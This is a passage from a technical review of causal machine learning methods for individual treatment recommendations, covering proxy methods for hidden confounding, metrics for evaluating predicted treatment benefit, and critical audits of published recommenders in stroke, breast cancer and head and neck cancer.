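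The choice of proxies may explain the result. The proxies were blood tests from the first 24 hours in intensive care, when patients also received the catheter. Doctors may have based the decision to use the catheter on a test result, or the catheter may have changed a test result. Either would break the requirement that treatment and the outcome proxy be linked only through the confounder and recorded characteristics. The sensitivity analysis of the same data does not contradict the proxy result, because it shows only what effect a confounder could have.

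Brahma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference for Censored Outcomes*, replace the straight-line regressions with neural networks or kernel methods. They look for a "bridge", a function $h$ of the outcome proxy $W$ that satisfies

$$P(T > t \mid Z, X, a) = E[\,h(t, W, X, a) \mid Z, X, a\,],$$

where $Z$ is the treatment proxy. Averaging $h$ over all patients then gives survival under treatment $a$. In the example, $h = 0.04W - 0.5$ with $W$ in kilograms. Average grip strength is 25 kg, so survival is 50% under either treatment.

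In place of no hidden confounding, the method makes several assumptions:

- The treatment proxy does not affect survival or the outcome proxy, and treatment does not affect the outcome proxy.
- Recorded characteristics and the hidden confounder together account for all the confounding.
- The proxies contain enough information about the confounder. A yes-or-no proxy, for instance, cannot represent three distinct levels of frailty.
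- Dropout is unrelated to prognosis given treatment, the recorded characteristics and both proxies.

The full method adds a treatment bridge to the outcome bridge. In theory, this makes it doubly robust if the censoring model is correct. Brahma and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation may not be doubly robust, because it fits the treatment bridge using the outcome bridge. The kernel version performed best on their simulated and partly simulated data, and the neural version was the most stable on records from the Framingham Heart Study.

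The R package *adjustedCurves* (2024) includes two proxy methods that, like the method of Brahma and colleagues, produce survival curves for a whole population. Correcting the average effect does not correct false differences between patients, so a recommender would need proxies strong enough to support a separate correction in each subgroup.

### Can rich records or images capture the missing variable?

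Developers sometimes reply that hundreds of variables, clinical notes or scans effectively give a model information about the confounder. In partial support, Gutman and colleagues reasonably argue that doctors usually weigh a limited number of factors and can be influenced only by information available when they decide. The reply is most plausible when a team chooses treatment from documents the model also receives, such as a scan and a pathology report. It is less plausible when doctors rely on how a patient walks into the room, what she wants, or how much help she has at home.

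The type of data matters more than the amount. Digitised tumour slides may show how aggressive a cancer is, but they contain little information about whether the patient could tolerate chemotherapy. Muscle scans may be more useful for that.

Even a good substitute leaves some bias. Suppose a network can tell from scans whether a patient is fit or frail, and is right 80% of the time in both treatment groups. If we adjust for its output, the useless treatment still appears to raise survival by 10.9 points, down from 16. At 95% accuracy, the apparent benefit is still 3.5 points, which is more than the smallest worthwhile benefit in the earlier table.

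The most direct test is to measure the missing variable in a sample of patients. Nurses could score frailty in a few hundred new patients, and researchers could check whether the score still predicts treatment and survival after the model accounts for the records and images. If it predicts both, the records and images are missing a confounder. Researchers can also repeat the negative control checks with and without the images. If the false effect on influenza deaths disappears when they add the images, the images probably contain some of the missing information. If the estimated treatment effect stays the same, that proves little, because the images may contain no information about the confounder.

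### An example from hospital records

Gutman and colleagues designed a procedure for building treatment recommenders from hospital records and tried it on a difficult decision in heart failure. These patients often need diuretics to remove excess fluid, but some develop kidney injury in hospital. Doctors must then decide whether to lower the dose or to maintain or raise it. No clear guideline exists, so similar patients receive different treatment. The outcome was how far creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, returned to its admission level within a week, rather than survival.

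The team spent several months with the doctors and asked what influenced their decisions. The hospital's records contained every factor the doctors named, and the models used about 200 variables. The data covered 2,157 hospital stays, with 530 set aside for testing.

The procedure withholds advice when a patient's propensity score falls outside the range where both choices were common, here 0.21 to 0.90, or when the range of possible effects includes zero under an assumed amount of hidden confounding. The team allowed the odds of treatment to be wrong by a factor of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. Even without accounting for sampling error, this small allowance removed the advice for another 139 patients. That is about 30% of those with adequate overlap, whose number the paper gives as both 461 and 481.

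The main results use the larger group, without those 139 withdrawals. Under the doctors' actual decisions, creatinine returned on average 22.1% of the way to its starting level. The estimated return was 45.8% under the best model's advice and 37.6% under a rule of lowering everyone's dose. The best model beat that rule in 8,058 of 10,000 resampled datasets, which Gutman and colleagues do not consider a significant advantage. Lowering everyone's dose did worse than current care on readmission for heart failure within 30 days, and a different model appeared to balance creatinine recovery and readmission better.

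The 22.1% is an observed average, but the other two figures are estimates that assume no hidden confounding. For example, if doctors tended to lower the dose in patients who already looked better, those patients' kidneys might have recovered on either dose, and both estimates would be too high. The models' predicted effects also correlated only weakly with one another, which Gutman and colleagues describe in their own guidelines as a possible sign of hidden confounding. They call for a clinical trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the recommendations.

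## Measuring accuracy when only one outcome is observed

The kidney models of Gutman and colleagues often predicted different treatment effects for the same patient. Analysts could not check these predictions against the patient's true effect, because it is never observed. They have to measure accuracy indirectly, and the usual scores for survival forecasts are poorly suited for this.

### Equal scores, opposite advice

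The C-index and the Brier score use only the prediction for the treatment each patient received. At five years, the Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted survival and the outcome, with 1 for alive and 0 for dead. Suppose two models make these predictions:

| Patient | Received | Predicted survival on it, both models | Outcome | Other treatment, model 1 | Other treatment, model 2 |
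|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80% | Alive | 72% | 88% |
| 2 | B | 70% | Alive | 78% | 62% |
| 3 | A | 40% | Died in year 3 | 32% | 48% |
| 4 | B | 30% | Died in year 1 | 38% | 22% |

Both models have a C-index of 1 and a Brier score of 0.095, but model 1 recommends A for all four patients and model 2 recommends B.

In a larger dataset, patients similar to patient 1 would have received B, and errors in the last two columns would affect the score, but only slightly. If true survival is 70% under A and 62% under B, a model that swaps the two figures has an expected Brier score of 0.229, compared with 0.223 for a model that predicts them correctly. The first model could offset this difference by using age or tumour stage slightly better.

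### C-for-benefit

Van Klaveren and colleagues designed the c-for-benefit to score how well a model ranks patients by benefit. The analyst pairs each patient on A with a patient on B who has a similar predicted benefit, and averages the two predictions to get the pair's predicted benefit. The pair's observed benefit is 1 if only the A patient survived, −1 if only the B patient survived, and 0 if both survived or both died. The analyst then compares pairs whose observed benefits differ. The score is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the larger observed benefit also had the larger predicted benefit.

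Suppose four pairs have predicted benefits of 12, 9, 6 and 2 percentage points and observed benefits of 1, −1, 0 and 0. Five comparisons count, and the model ranks three of them correctly, so it scores 0.6.

Even a perfect model may score close to 0.5. In *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination*, Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2026) calculated the score of a model that predicted every patient's true CATE exactly in 20 hypothetical populations. The scores ranged from 0.537 to 0.977. In the population with the lowest score, the CATE had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Scores above 0.95 required a population in which treatment almost always helped some patients and almost always harmed others.

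Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2022), in *Methodological concerns about 'concordance-statistic for benefit' as a measure of discrimination*, object that a perfect model can score below chance on this measure. In their example, surgery helps 74% of patients with low-grade tumours and harms 25%, a net benefit of 49 percentage points. It helps 68% of patients with high-grade tumours and harms 14%, a net benefit of 54 points. A correct model therefore ranks high-grade patients first. But if we draw one patient from each group, the low-grade patient has the larger individual benefit in 23.8% of draws and the high-grade patient in only 22.2%, so the correct model scores 0.491, just below the 0.5 expected by chance.

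The score also depends on how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, which can't be learned from any data, and on how the analyst forms the pairs. In simulated populations, pairing patients by their characteristics instead of their predicted benefit changed the score by up to 0.25, though usually by less than 0.05. The problem of perfect models scoring below chance looks milder in realistic cases. When the two outcomes were independent given recorded characteristics, the lowest score Xia and colleagues found for a perfect model was 0.483.

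They prefer the concentration of benefit, which measures how unevenly benefit is spread across patients. This measure is also flawed, because it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the average effect is zero. Bouvier and colleagues show that this happens even in a population where the CATE had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*, explain why pairing causes trouble. A fit 50-year-old and a frail 80-year-old can have the same predicted benefit, so the difference between their outcomes mostly reflects prognosis. This noise tends to pull the score towards 0.5. Their alternative, the model-based c-for-benefit, does without pairs:

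$$\text{mbcb} = \frac{\sum_{k \ne l} P_{kl}\; 1(\hat b_k > \hat b_l)}{\sum_{k \ne l} P_{kl}}.$$

Here $\hat b_k$ is patient $k$'s predicted benefit, and $P_{kl}$ is the estimated probability that $k$ benefits more than $l$. Tied predictions count half. The method calculates $P_{kl}$ from survival probabilities under each treatment and assumes that a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are independent.

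The analyst must estimate $P_{kl}$ with a new model fitted to independent data. If the model being tested supplies these probabilities, the result shows only how well that model would rank patients if it were correct. In simulations with 1,000 new patients, the model-based score had a typical error of 0.022 to 0.025, the lowest of the four versions tested. This error is still large when even a perfect model might score only 0.54.

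### Calibration of predicted benefit

Calibration asks whether patients with a predicted benefit of 10 points gain 10 points on average. The analyst sorts test patients by predicted benefit, divides them into groups, and compares survival between the treatments within each group. The results might look like this:

| Group | Mean predicted benefit | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 1 point | 6 points |
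| Middle third | 8 points | 8 points |
| Highest third | 15 points | 10 points |

The average prediction is right, but predicted benefit rises by 14 points from the lowest group to the highest, while observed benefit rises by only 4. The calibration slope is 4/14, or about 0.3. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the predicted differences between patients are too large. If 3 points is the smallest worthwhile benefit, doctors who followed this model would wrongly withhold A from the lowest third.

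Hoogland and colleagues point out that the cut-offs between groups are arbitrary and the groups often small. They estimate the slope by regression instead. For patients on A,

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{death}) = \text{risk under B} + \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{predicted effect of A},$$

with the risk and the effect both in log-odds. Perfect predictions give $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 1$. The analyst again needs independent data to estimate the risk under B.

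A model that gives every patient the same prediction, the average benefit, can be well calibrated in every group it forms, so good calibration is not evidence that patients need different advice.

### Targeting curves

A targeting curve shows how much more the patients at the top of the model's ranking benefit than patients in general. For the share $q$ of patients with the highest predicted benefit,

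$$\text{TOC}(q) = \text{average effect in the top } q - \text{average effect in everyone}.$$

The area under the curve from $q = 0$ to $1$, called the AUTOC, is zero on average for a random ranking. Suppose half of all patients gain 16 points from A and the other half gain nothing, so the average gain is 8 points. With a perfect ranking, the curve stays at 8 points (16 minus 8) until $q = 0.5$, then falls to zero as patients who gain nothing enter the group. The area is $8 \ln 2$, or about 5.5 points.

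The curve compares groups of patients on each treatment, so it avoids pairing individuals. It uses only the order of the predictions, so doubling every predicted benefit leaves the AUTOC unchanged. Analysts therefore need to check calibration as well.

### The value of following a rule

Doctors and patients care most about how many patients would survive if everyone followed the model's advice. If $d(x)$ is the recommended treatment and $Y$ is 1 for patients alive at the horizon, an estimate is

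$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1(W_i = d(x_i))\,Y_i}{P(W_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to A or B with equal probability, and the model recommends A for 600 of them and B for 400. Of the 300 patients who were recommended A and received it, 225 survive. Of the 200 who were recommended B and received it, 140 survive. If everyone followed the model's advice, the estimated number of survivors would be $(225 + 140)/0.5 = 730$ per 1,000, or 73%. Survival among all 500 patients who received A is 70%, so the advice seems to add 3 points over giving everybody A. Only the 400 patients for whom the model recommends B contribute to that gain, and its 95% interval is about −0.7 to 6.7 points.

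The fair comparison for a model's advice is the best simple policy, usually treating everyone or treating no one. Some papers instead compare the advice with its opposite, which can make a useless model look good. If treatment A adds 8 points to every patient's chance of survival and a model recommends it to a random 90% of patients, following the advice gives 69.2% survival and doing the opposite gives 62.8%. The model appears to add 6.4 points, but giving everyone A would give 70% survival.

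### Censored and non-randomised data

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models to Measure Individualized Treatment Effects* (Roblin, Cournède and Michiels, 2025) adapted these measures to survival times. The table lists what an analyst has to add to each measure.

| Measure | With censoring | Without randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| C-for-benefit | A rule for pairs in which nobody knows who died first; Roblin and colleagues count them as 0 | Pairing on every confounder, or a model-based version that adjusts for them |
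| Calibration | Kaplan–Meier survival in each group, or weights for patients who stayed in follow-up | Propensity weights within each group |
| Targeting curve | Pseudo-outcomes corrected for dropout | Doubly robust pseudo-outcomes |
| Value of the rule | Division by the probability of remaining in follow-up | Each patient's own propensity score in the denominator |

A patient who had a 50% chance of receiving the treatment she got and an 80% chance of remaining in follow-up counts as 2.5 patients in the value estimate. Without the propensity weights, the estimate in effect compares patients whose treatment matched the advice with those whose treatment did not, and the first group may have been healthier to begin with.

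Test records can share the hidden confounding of the training records, and no weighting solves this problem. In the earlier example, a useless treatment seemed to raise survival by 16 points in the old and lower it by 16 points in the young. Other patients from the same hospitals would show the same false differences, so a model that had learned them would appear perfectly calibrated on those patients' records and have a positive AUTOC. The estimated survival under its advice would be 58%, but true survival would be 50% whatever treatment anyone received. Results from records therefore need the same sensitivity analysis as the predictions, and a randomised trial is a far better test.

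### Choosing between candidate models

Developers usually train many versions of a model and need a score for choosing one. Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects*, tested seven scores in 16 simulations, half of them with non-random treatment. They used 1,000 patients to train the candidates, 1,000 to choose between them and 1,000 to measure the chosen model's true error. The most consistent score was the R-loss,

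$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[(Y_i - \hat m_i) - (W_i - \hat e_i)\,\hat\tau(x_i)\Big]^2,$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the candidate's predicted effect and, as in the causal survival forest, $\hat m_i$ is the expected outcome and $\hat e_i$ the propensity score. In one randomised simulation, the models chosen by R-loss had an average squared error of 0.035 in the treatment effect, compared with 0.808 for those chosen by ordinary forecast error. It did not always win. In one non-randomised simulation, forecast error led to an error of 0.020 and R-loss to 1.986.

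Choosing the model with the highest estimated value worked less well, even when the goal was to make the best treatment decisions. Schuler and colleagues suggest that this score discards information because it depends only on which side of the threshold each prediction falls. They still consider it suitable for judging the final rule. Their simulations had no censoring or hidden confounding. In survival data, $Y$ needs a correction for censoring, and a confounded model can still have a low R-loss on patient records.

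### Seventeen methods on two aspirin trials

*Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to two randomised trials of aspirin after stroke, the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients) and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (21,106 patients). Random assignment ruled out confounding, and the trials were far larger than most cancer datasets.

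They tested 17 methods, including separate models for each treatment, causal forests and two neural networks. The models used 16 characteristics recorded in both trials, such as age, blood pressure, consciousness and neurological deficits, plus three more in the international trial. The main outcome was death or dependency, measured at six months in the international trial and four weeks in the Chinese one. They trained each method on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The table gives some results from the international trial. In the last two columns, 1 is perfect, and a negative value means the model did worse than assuming the same effect for everyone.

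| Method | C-for-benefit, training | C-for-benefit, test | Calibration R², training | Calibration R², test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |
| BART with filled-in missing outcomes | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |
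| GANITE, a neural network | 0.519 | 0.512 | −0.647 | −1.870 |

All 17 test scores lay between 0.491 and 0.524. BART with filled-in outcomes scored 0.506 in the Chinese trial, with an R² of −2.660, although it had looked promising. Training on one trial and testing on the other did not help. Methods trained on the international trial scored between 0.480 and 0.529 in the Chinese trial. Many of the same models predicted the outcomes themselves well.

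The model-based c-for-benefit barely fell for most methods, for example from 0.553 to 0.551 for logistic regression. This is weak evidence in their favour, because the score stays stable when the model being tested also supplies the benefit probabilities.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods failed, through overfitting or poor design. The random forests clearly did overfit, because they had largely memorised the training patients' outcomes. But the test scores could also be explained by aspirin's benefit varying little between patients, or varying with something the trials did not record. Aspirin prevents death or dependency in only about one stroke patient in a hundred. If half of all patients gained nothing and the other half gained 2.6 percentage points, a perfect model would score about 0.51. With roughly 3,000 pairs in the test data, chance alone can move the score by nearly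 0.02 in either direction, so this trial could not have distinguished a perfect model from a useless one.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Little variation in benefit would explain why no method found any, but a good method should then have predicted nearly the same benefit for everyone instead of confidently sorting patients into those helped and those harmed. Two versions of penalised logistic regression, which removes weak patterns, scored 0.500 and 0.501 on test patients from the two trials combined. Chen and colleagues count this as a failure to produce valid individual estimates, but predicting the same benefit for everyone may have been correct. In their simulations with real variation and 20,000 patients, logistic methods recovered the effects when the true relationships had a logistic form, while causal forests and separate random forests did poorly.

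The study used binary outcomes, so it did not test survival models or methods for handling censoring. Its warning about training scores still applies to these models and methods.

### Trials with survival outcomes

Roblin and colleagues compared five survival methods: a penalised Cox model, two Cox-type neural networks (CoxCC and CoxTime), a causal survival forest, and an interaction forest, which searches for pairs of variables that act jointly. Some of the methods did well on the c-for-benefit in simulated trials with strong, curved interactions between treatment and patient characteristics. In one simulation, the interaction forest scored 0.561, almost the same as the score for the true effects (0.562), while the penalised Cox model scored 0.504. The table shows results from another simulation, with 1,000 training patients.

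| Method | C-for-benefit | Typical error in predicted effect | AUTOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0.583 | 0 | – |
| Penalised Cox | 0.583 | 16 points | −0.5 points |
| CoxCC | 0.611 | 21 points | −1.2 points |
| CoxTime | 0.616 | 21 points | −2.0 points |
| Interaction forest | 0.608 | 15 points | −2.3 points |
| Causal survival forest | 0.540 | 17 points | −1.9 points |

Three methods scored higher than the true effects did, the flaw that Xia and colleagues described. The two networks had the highest c-for-benefit but also the largest errors. No method ranked patients better than chance by the AUTOC. Whether machine learning succeeded in these simulations therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

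They also analysed three sets of cancer trial data. The largest was a trial of 1,574 women with early breast cancer, who had chemotherapy with or without the drug trastuzumab. These are the results for disease-free survival at two years:

| Method | C-index | C-for-benefit | AUTOC | Advice v its opposite | Advice v treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised Cox | 0.505 | 0.729 | 0.9 points | 0.1 points | −4.0 points |
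| CoxCC | 0.588 | 0.512 | 0.6 points | 7.4 points | −0.4 points |
| CoxTime | 0.586 | 0.504 | 0.9 points | 6.6 points | −0.7 points |
| Interaction forest | 0.503 | 0.744 | 5.7 points | 0.0 points | −4.1 points |
| Causal survival forest | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.9 points | 7.8 points | −0.1 points |

The networks predicted outcomes best, but their ranking of patients by treatment benefit was close to chance. The interaction forest had the highest c-for-benefit and the only AUTOC whose interval excluded zero (1.9 to 9.9 points). Yet using it to decide treatment would have been worse than giving everyone trastuzumab, apparently because women who would have benefited from the drug would not have received it.

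The causal survival forest may have scored 7.8 points because it recommended trastuzumab to nearly everyone. Its advice would then match treating everyone, as the last column suggests, and the 7.8 points would be roughly the drug's average benefit. This explanation is simpler than Roblin and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the forest separates out a high-benefit group. In all three datasets, no method's advice had a higher estimated value than treating everyone.

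The high c-for-benefit scores also warrant caution. Bouvier and colleagues found that a perfect model scored 0.719 in a population where the CATE had a standard deviation of 32 points, far more variation than trastuzumab is likely to produce. Their calculation used binary outcomes, so the comparison is rough. In the cancer analyses, Roblin and colleagues resampled patients before dividing them into training and test groups, so copies of the same patient could appear in both. This may have inflated the scores of the more flexible methods.

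### How many patients it takes

Detecting that a benefit varies takes many more patients than detecting the benefit itself. In a trial with equal arms and about 66% survival, the standard error of the average effect is $\sqrt{4p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is survival and $n$ is the number of patients. If the analyst splits the patients in half, the standard error of the difference between the two halves' effects is twice as large. The table shows how many patients are needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

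| What the trial should detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| An average benefit of 8 points | 1,100 |
| Benefits of 4 points in one half and 12 in the other | 4,400 |
| Benefits of 6 points in one half and 10 in the other | 17,600 |

These figures assume that the model splits the patients perfectly and that nobody drops out. They also count only test patients, not the additional patients needed to train the model.

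In the international aspirin trial, the third of the data used for testing was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more between halves. The whole trial was large enough to detect differences of about 4 points or more, which is still roughly three times aspirin's average benefit. Most cancer datasets are smaller, and those with few deaths provide less information than others with the same number of patients.

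Resampling cannot make up for a small dataset. Hoogland and colleagues simulated development datasets of 500 to 1,000 patients and found that resampling gave less accurate calibration slopes than assuming a slope of 1. Testing on 1,000 new patients was better, but the estimated slope still had a typical error of about 0.2, even after they set aside the most extreme results.

### A minimum set of tests

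A developer should fix the outcome, the horizon, the smallest worthwhile benefit and the definition of failure before opening the test data. The test patients should come from a trial if possible, and otherwise from hospitals that supplied no training data. These tests are a reasonable minimum:

| Test | The model fails if |
|---|---|
| Survival forecasts under each treatment separately | Predicted survival is clearly wrong on either treatment |
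| R-loss compared with a model that gives everyone the average effect | The R-loss is no lower |
| Calibration of benefit in groups, with a slope | The interval for the slope includes zero, or lies wholly below 1 and recalibration does not correct it |
| Targeting curve | The interval for the AUTOC includes zero |
| Value of the advice compared with the best simple policy | The interval for the gain includes zero |
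| For records, the same tests under plausible hidden confounding | The gain disappears |

The c-for-benefit can be reported alongside these results, but the objections to it are too serious for a model to pass or fail on it. A score calculated on the training patients should never count towards a pass.

An interval that includes zero may only mean that the test was too small, but the model still fails because nobody has shown that its advice improves on a simple policy. If the model forecasts survival well under each treatment but fails the tests of how benefit varies between patients, doctors can still combine its forecast of a patient's risk with the average effect from a trial. A model with a slope below 1 needs testing again after recalibration, on patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it.

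## A worked audit: a treatment recommender for head and neck cancer

The evidence for several published recommenders comes from a simpler test than those above, called the agreement comparison. Researchers run the model on past patients and compare those whose treatment matched its advice with those whose treatment did not. If the first group lived longer, the researchers conclude that following the advice would prolong life.

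### The original experiment

The comparison comes from the DeepSurv paper, in which Katzman and colleagues trained the network on the Rotterdam breast cancer records and used it to recommend for or against hormone therapy for the 686 German patients. Median survival was 40.1 months in women whose treatment matched the recommendation and 31.8 months in the others. They concluded that patients would live significantly longer if everyone followed the network's recommendations.

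They describe the German data as coming from a randomised trial, but this is only partly true for hormone therapy. Krzykalla, Saadati and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-based exploratory identification of predictive biomarkers in non-randomized data*, explain that women could decline randomisation and choose their treatment with their doctor. From December 1986 the trial also stopped randomising premenopausal women to tamoxifen, the hormone drug, and randomised only the length of their chemotherapy. Schrod and colleagues put the randomised share at about 65%. If that includes the 100 patients randomised only for chemotherapy, the trial randomised tamoxifen use for only about half of the women.

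Full randomisation would not have made the result much more informative. When Schrod and colleagues retrained DeepSurv on the same data, it recommended hormone therapy for every woman and still passed the test (p = 0.0034). The women treated as recommended were those who had hormone therapy, so the test compared the two treatment groups. Katzman and colleagues had left the ordinary Cox model out of their comparison because it would also have recommended the same treatment for everyone.

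BITES advised hormone therapy for 83.4% of the women and had a much lower p-value (0.000016). However, in the fairer comparison, with all women who had hormone therapy, those treated as BITES advised did not do significantly better. Krzykalla and colleagues searched the same trial for characteristics that predict who benefits from tamoxifen, using relapse within two years as the outcome. They found none, though the trial was small enough that they could have missed modest differences.

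### What changes in non-randomised records

Suppose chemoradiation (chemotherapy with radiotherapy) and surgery work equally well. Of 1,000 patients, half are fit and have a five-year survival rate of 70%, and half are frail and have a rate of 30%. Doctors give chemoradiation to 80% of each group. A model recommends chemoradiation for fit patients and surgery for frail patients.

| Patients | Advised | Received | Number | Alive at five years |
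|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Chemoradiation | Chemoradiation | 400 | 280 |
| Fit | Chemoradiation | Surgery | 100 | 70 |
| Frail | Surgery | Chemoradiation | 400 | 120 |
| Frail | Surgery | Surgery | 100 | 30 |

Among the 500 patients treated as advised, 310 (62%) are alive, compared with 190 (38%) of the other 500. Following the advice seems to save 24 lives per 100 patients, although the choice of treatment makes no difference to survival. The model advised chemoradiation for the fit patients, and most patients had chemoradiation, so most of those treated as advised are fit. The same comparison in a randomised trial with 80% of patients in one arm would give the same false result.

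IPW corrects this example, giving 50% survival in both groups, but it cannot remove hidden confounding. In the earlier example where doctors treated fit old patients and frail young ones, a correctly weighted comparison would show 58% survival among patients whose treatment matched the recommendation and 42% among the others, even with a useless treatment.

### The study and its authors' case

*Individualized treatment recommendations for patients with locally advanced head and neck squamous* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to 7,376 patients from SEER, a US cancer registry programme. All had stage III or IVa cancer of the mouth, throat, larynx or sinuses. Chemoradiation was the main treatment for 5,326 of them, and 2,050 had surgery followed by radiotherapy, with or without chemotherapy. The study used BITES and four other models to recommend either chemoradiation or surgery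 and, for surgical patients, to recommend whether to add chemotherapy to the radiotherapy.

The question is reasonable because chemoradiation can spare a patient's larynx or tongue, trials are expensive, and guidelines are written for groups of patients. Zhang and colleagues set aside 30% of the patients for testing, based the advice on five-year RMST instead of an HR, and used weights to reduce bias. Among the 2,213 test patients for the first choice, those treated as BITES advised had a weighted HR for death of 0.84 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.98). Among the 651 test patients for the second choice, it was 0.77 (0.61 to 0.85).

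The paper's best evidence is a different analysis, which compares the treatments within each advice group. Surgery had a weighted HR of 0.60 (0.45 to 0.97) among patients whom BITES advised to have it, and 1.57 (1.38 to 1.77) among the rest. The paper also notes that much of the advice agrees with earlier research, such as the finding that chemotherapy works less well in older patients.

They acknowledge that the registry lacks some important variables, including HPV status and whether the tumour had invaded blood vessels. They also acknowledge that the model considers only survival, although other outcomes matter to patients too.

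### Overlap

Some tumour sites had almost no surgical patients:

| Tumour site | Chemoradiation | Surgery, then radiotherapy | Surgery, then chemoradiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonsil | 1,432 | 7 | 14 |
| Pyriform sinus | 270 | 3 | 0 |
| Hypopharynx | 207 | 3 | 6 |
| Larynx | 926 | 405 | 332 |
| Floor of mouth | 82 | 166 | 135 |

(The column totals and percentages fit 1,423 tonsil patients, so the paper probably transposed two digits.)

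BITES was nevertheless 40.6 percentage points more likely to advise surgery for tonsil cancer than for other cancers, after adjustment for other characteristics. With a 70/30 split, the training data would have included about 15 surgical tonsil patients and the test data about six. If the weights depended on tumour site alone, each surgical tonsil patient would count as about 69 people. For the second choice, BITES was 34.6 points more likely to advise chemotherapy in hypopharyngeal cancer, for which the whole dataset contains nine surgical patients. Overlap by site is much better for cancers of the larynx and the floor of the mouth.

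### Missing and mistimed variables

The listed inputs are age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, the tumour's site, side, size, grade and stage, and several lymph node variables. They leave out HPV status, general fitness, other illnesses and smoking. Doctors take fitness into account when choosing treatment. In the Toronto data of Fei and colleagues, 10.8% of patients on radiotherapy alone had poor performance status, compared with 4.0% of those on chemoradiation.

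A modest hidden confounder could explain the main result. The HR of 0.84 has an E-value of about 1.5, and the end of its interval nearest to 1 has an E-value of only 1.1. The missing HPV status could also have biased the result against the model. HPV-positive cancers are common in the tonsil and have a good prognosis. Nearly all the tonsil patients for whom the model recommended surgery had chemoradiation instead, so their good survival would have counted against the model's advice.

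The lymph node variables are a separate problem. They include the number of nodes, the number containing cancer, and whether the patient had lymph node surgery. Pathologists can count nodes fully only after a surgeon has removed them, so these inputs partly reveal which treatment the patient had. A new patient still choosing between surgery and chemoradiation would not have the same information.

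The study also selected patients using information from after the treatment decision. It excluded people with incomplete follow-up, and its surgical group includes only those who went on to have radiotherapy. That group therefore omits patients who died soon after surgery or became too ill for radiotherapy, which makes surgery look safer than it is.

### Results that contradict each other

The table gives the weighted results for the first choice. The last column is the integrated Brier score (lower is better) for chemoradiation and surgical patients. The guidelines row uses the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines and leaves out throat cancers.

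| Source of advice | HR | Gain in five-year RMST | Gain in five-year survival | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BITES | 0.84 | 10.4 months | 14.8 points | 0.21, 0.19 |
| Random survival forest | 0.85 | 9.7 months | 10.2 points | 0.17, 0.18 |
| Cox model | 0.98 | 4.8 months | 6.9 points | 0.17, 0.17 |
| Cox mixture | "Reference" | 4.3 months | −1.8 points | 0.20, 0.22 |
| DeepSurv | "Reference" | "Reference" | −1.8 points | 0.37, 0.29 |
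| Guidelines | 0.87 | −4.4 months | −8.3 points | – |

Patients treated according to the guidelines had a lower death rate (interval 0.73 to 0.96) but also lower five-year survival. Crossing survival curves could in principle produce this pattern, but the reversal would have to be very large here, because about four-fifths of all deaths in the dataset happened within five years. The paper's text reports no significant differences for the guideline result, although all three intervals exclude zero effect.

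The table lists "Reference" where it should give a weighted HR for the Cox mixture and DeepSurv. The two models have the same unweighted HR (0.77) and the same unweighted difference in RMST. Perhaps both recommended the same treatment to nearly every patient, as DeepSurv did in the German breast cancer data. If so, the comparison again measured only the difference between treatments.

BITES barely outperformed the random survival forest on the hazard ratio, and both the forest and the Cox model predicted survival more accurately than BITES did. These results only weakly support the claim that deep learning accounts for BITES's performance.

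One of the reported intervals is too narrow to be correct. Among surgical patients whom BITES advised against chemotherapy, the HR for adding it is 1.13, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.14. An interval that narrow would require roughly 21,000 deaths, and the entire dataset has 7,376 patients. It may be a misprint, but it also raises doubts about how the study calculated its other intervals.

### A "direct effect" of advice that nobody had seen

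Zhang and colleagues recognised that the groups might differ simply because one contained more surgical patients, so they included the treatment each patient received among the variables in their weights. They also divided the lower mortality of patients treated as advised into a part that passed through treatment and a "direct" part that did not. The direct part was about 3 percentage points for the first choice and 7 for the second. They interpret it as the effect of the model's recommendation, excluding the effect of the actual treatment.

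But BITES produced its advice years after these patients were treated, so the advice could not have changed anyone's survival. If a difference remains after removing the effect of treatment, the obvious explanation is that the two groups had different prognoses.

The fit and frail patients above show how this happens. Among the 800 who had chemoradiation, survival is 70% in those treated as advised and 30% in the others. Among the 200 who had surgery, it is 30% and 70%. The average difference is

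$$0.8 \times 40 - 0.2 \times 40 = 24 \text{ points},$$

exactly the false benefit from before. Holding treatment fixed did not remove it, because the analysis now compares fit and frail patients on the same treatment.

Adjusting for the patients' characteristics as well creates another problem. The characteristics $X$ determine the model's advice $d(X)$. Once the analyst also knows the treatment $W$, it is certain whether the two agree:

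$$P(W = d(X) \mid X, W) = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

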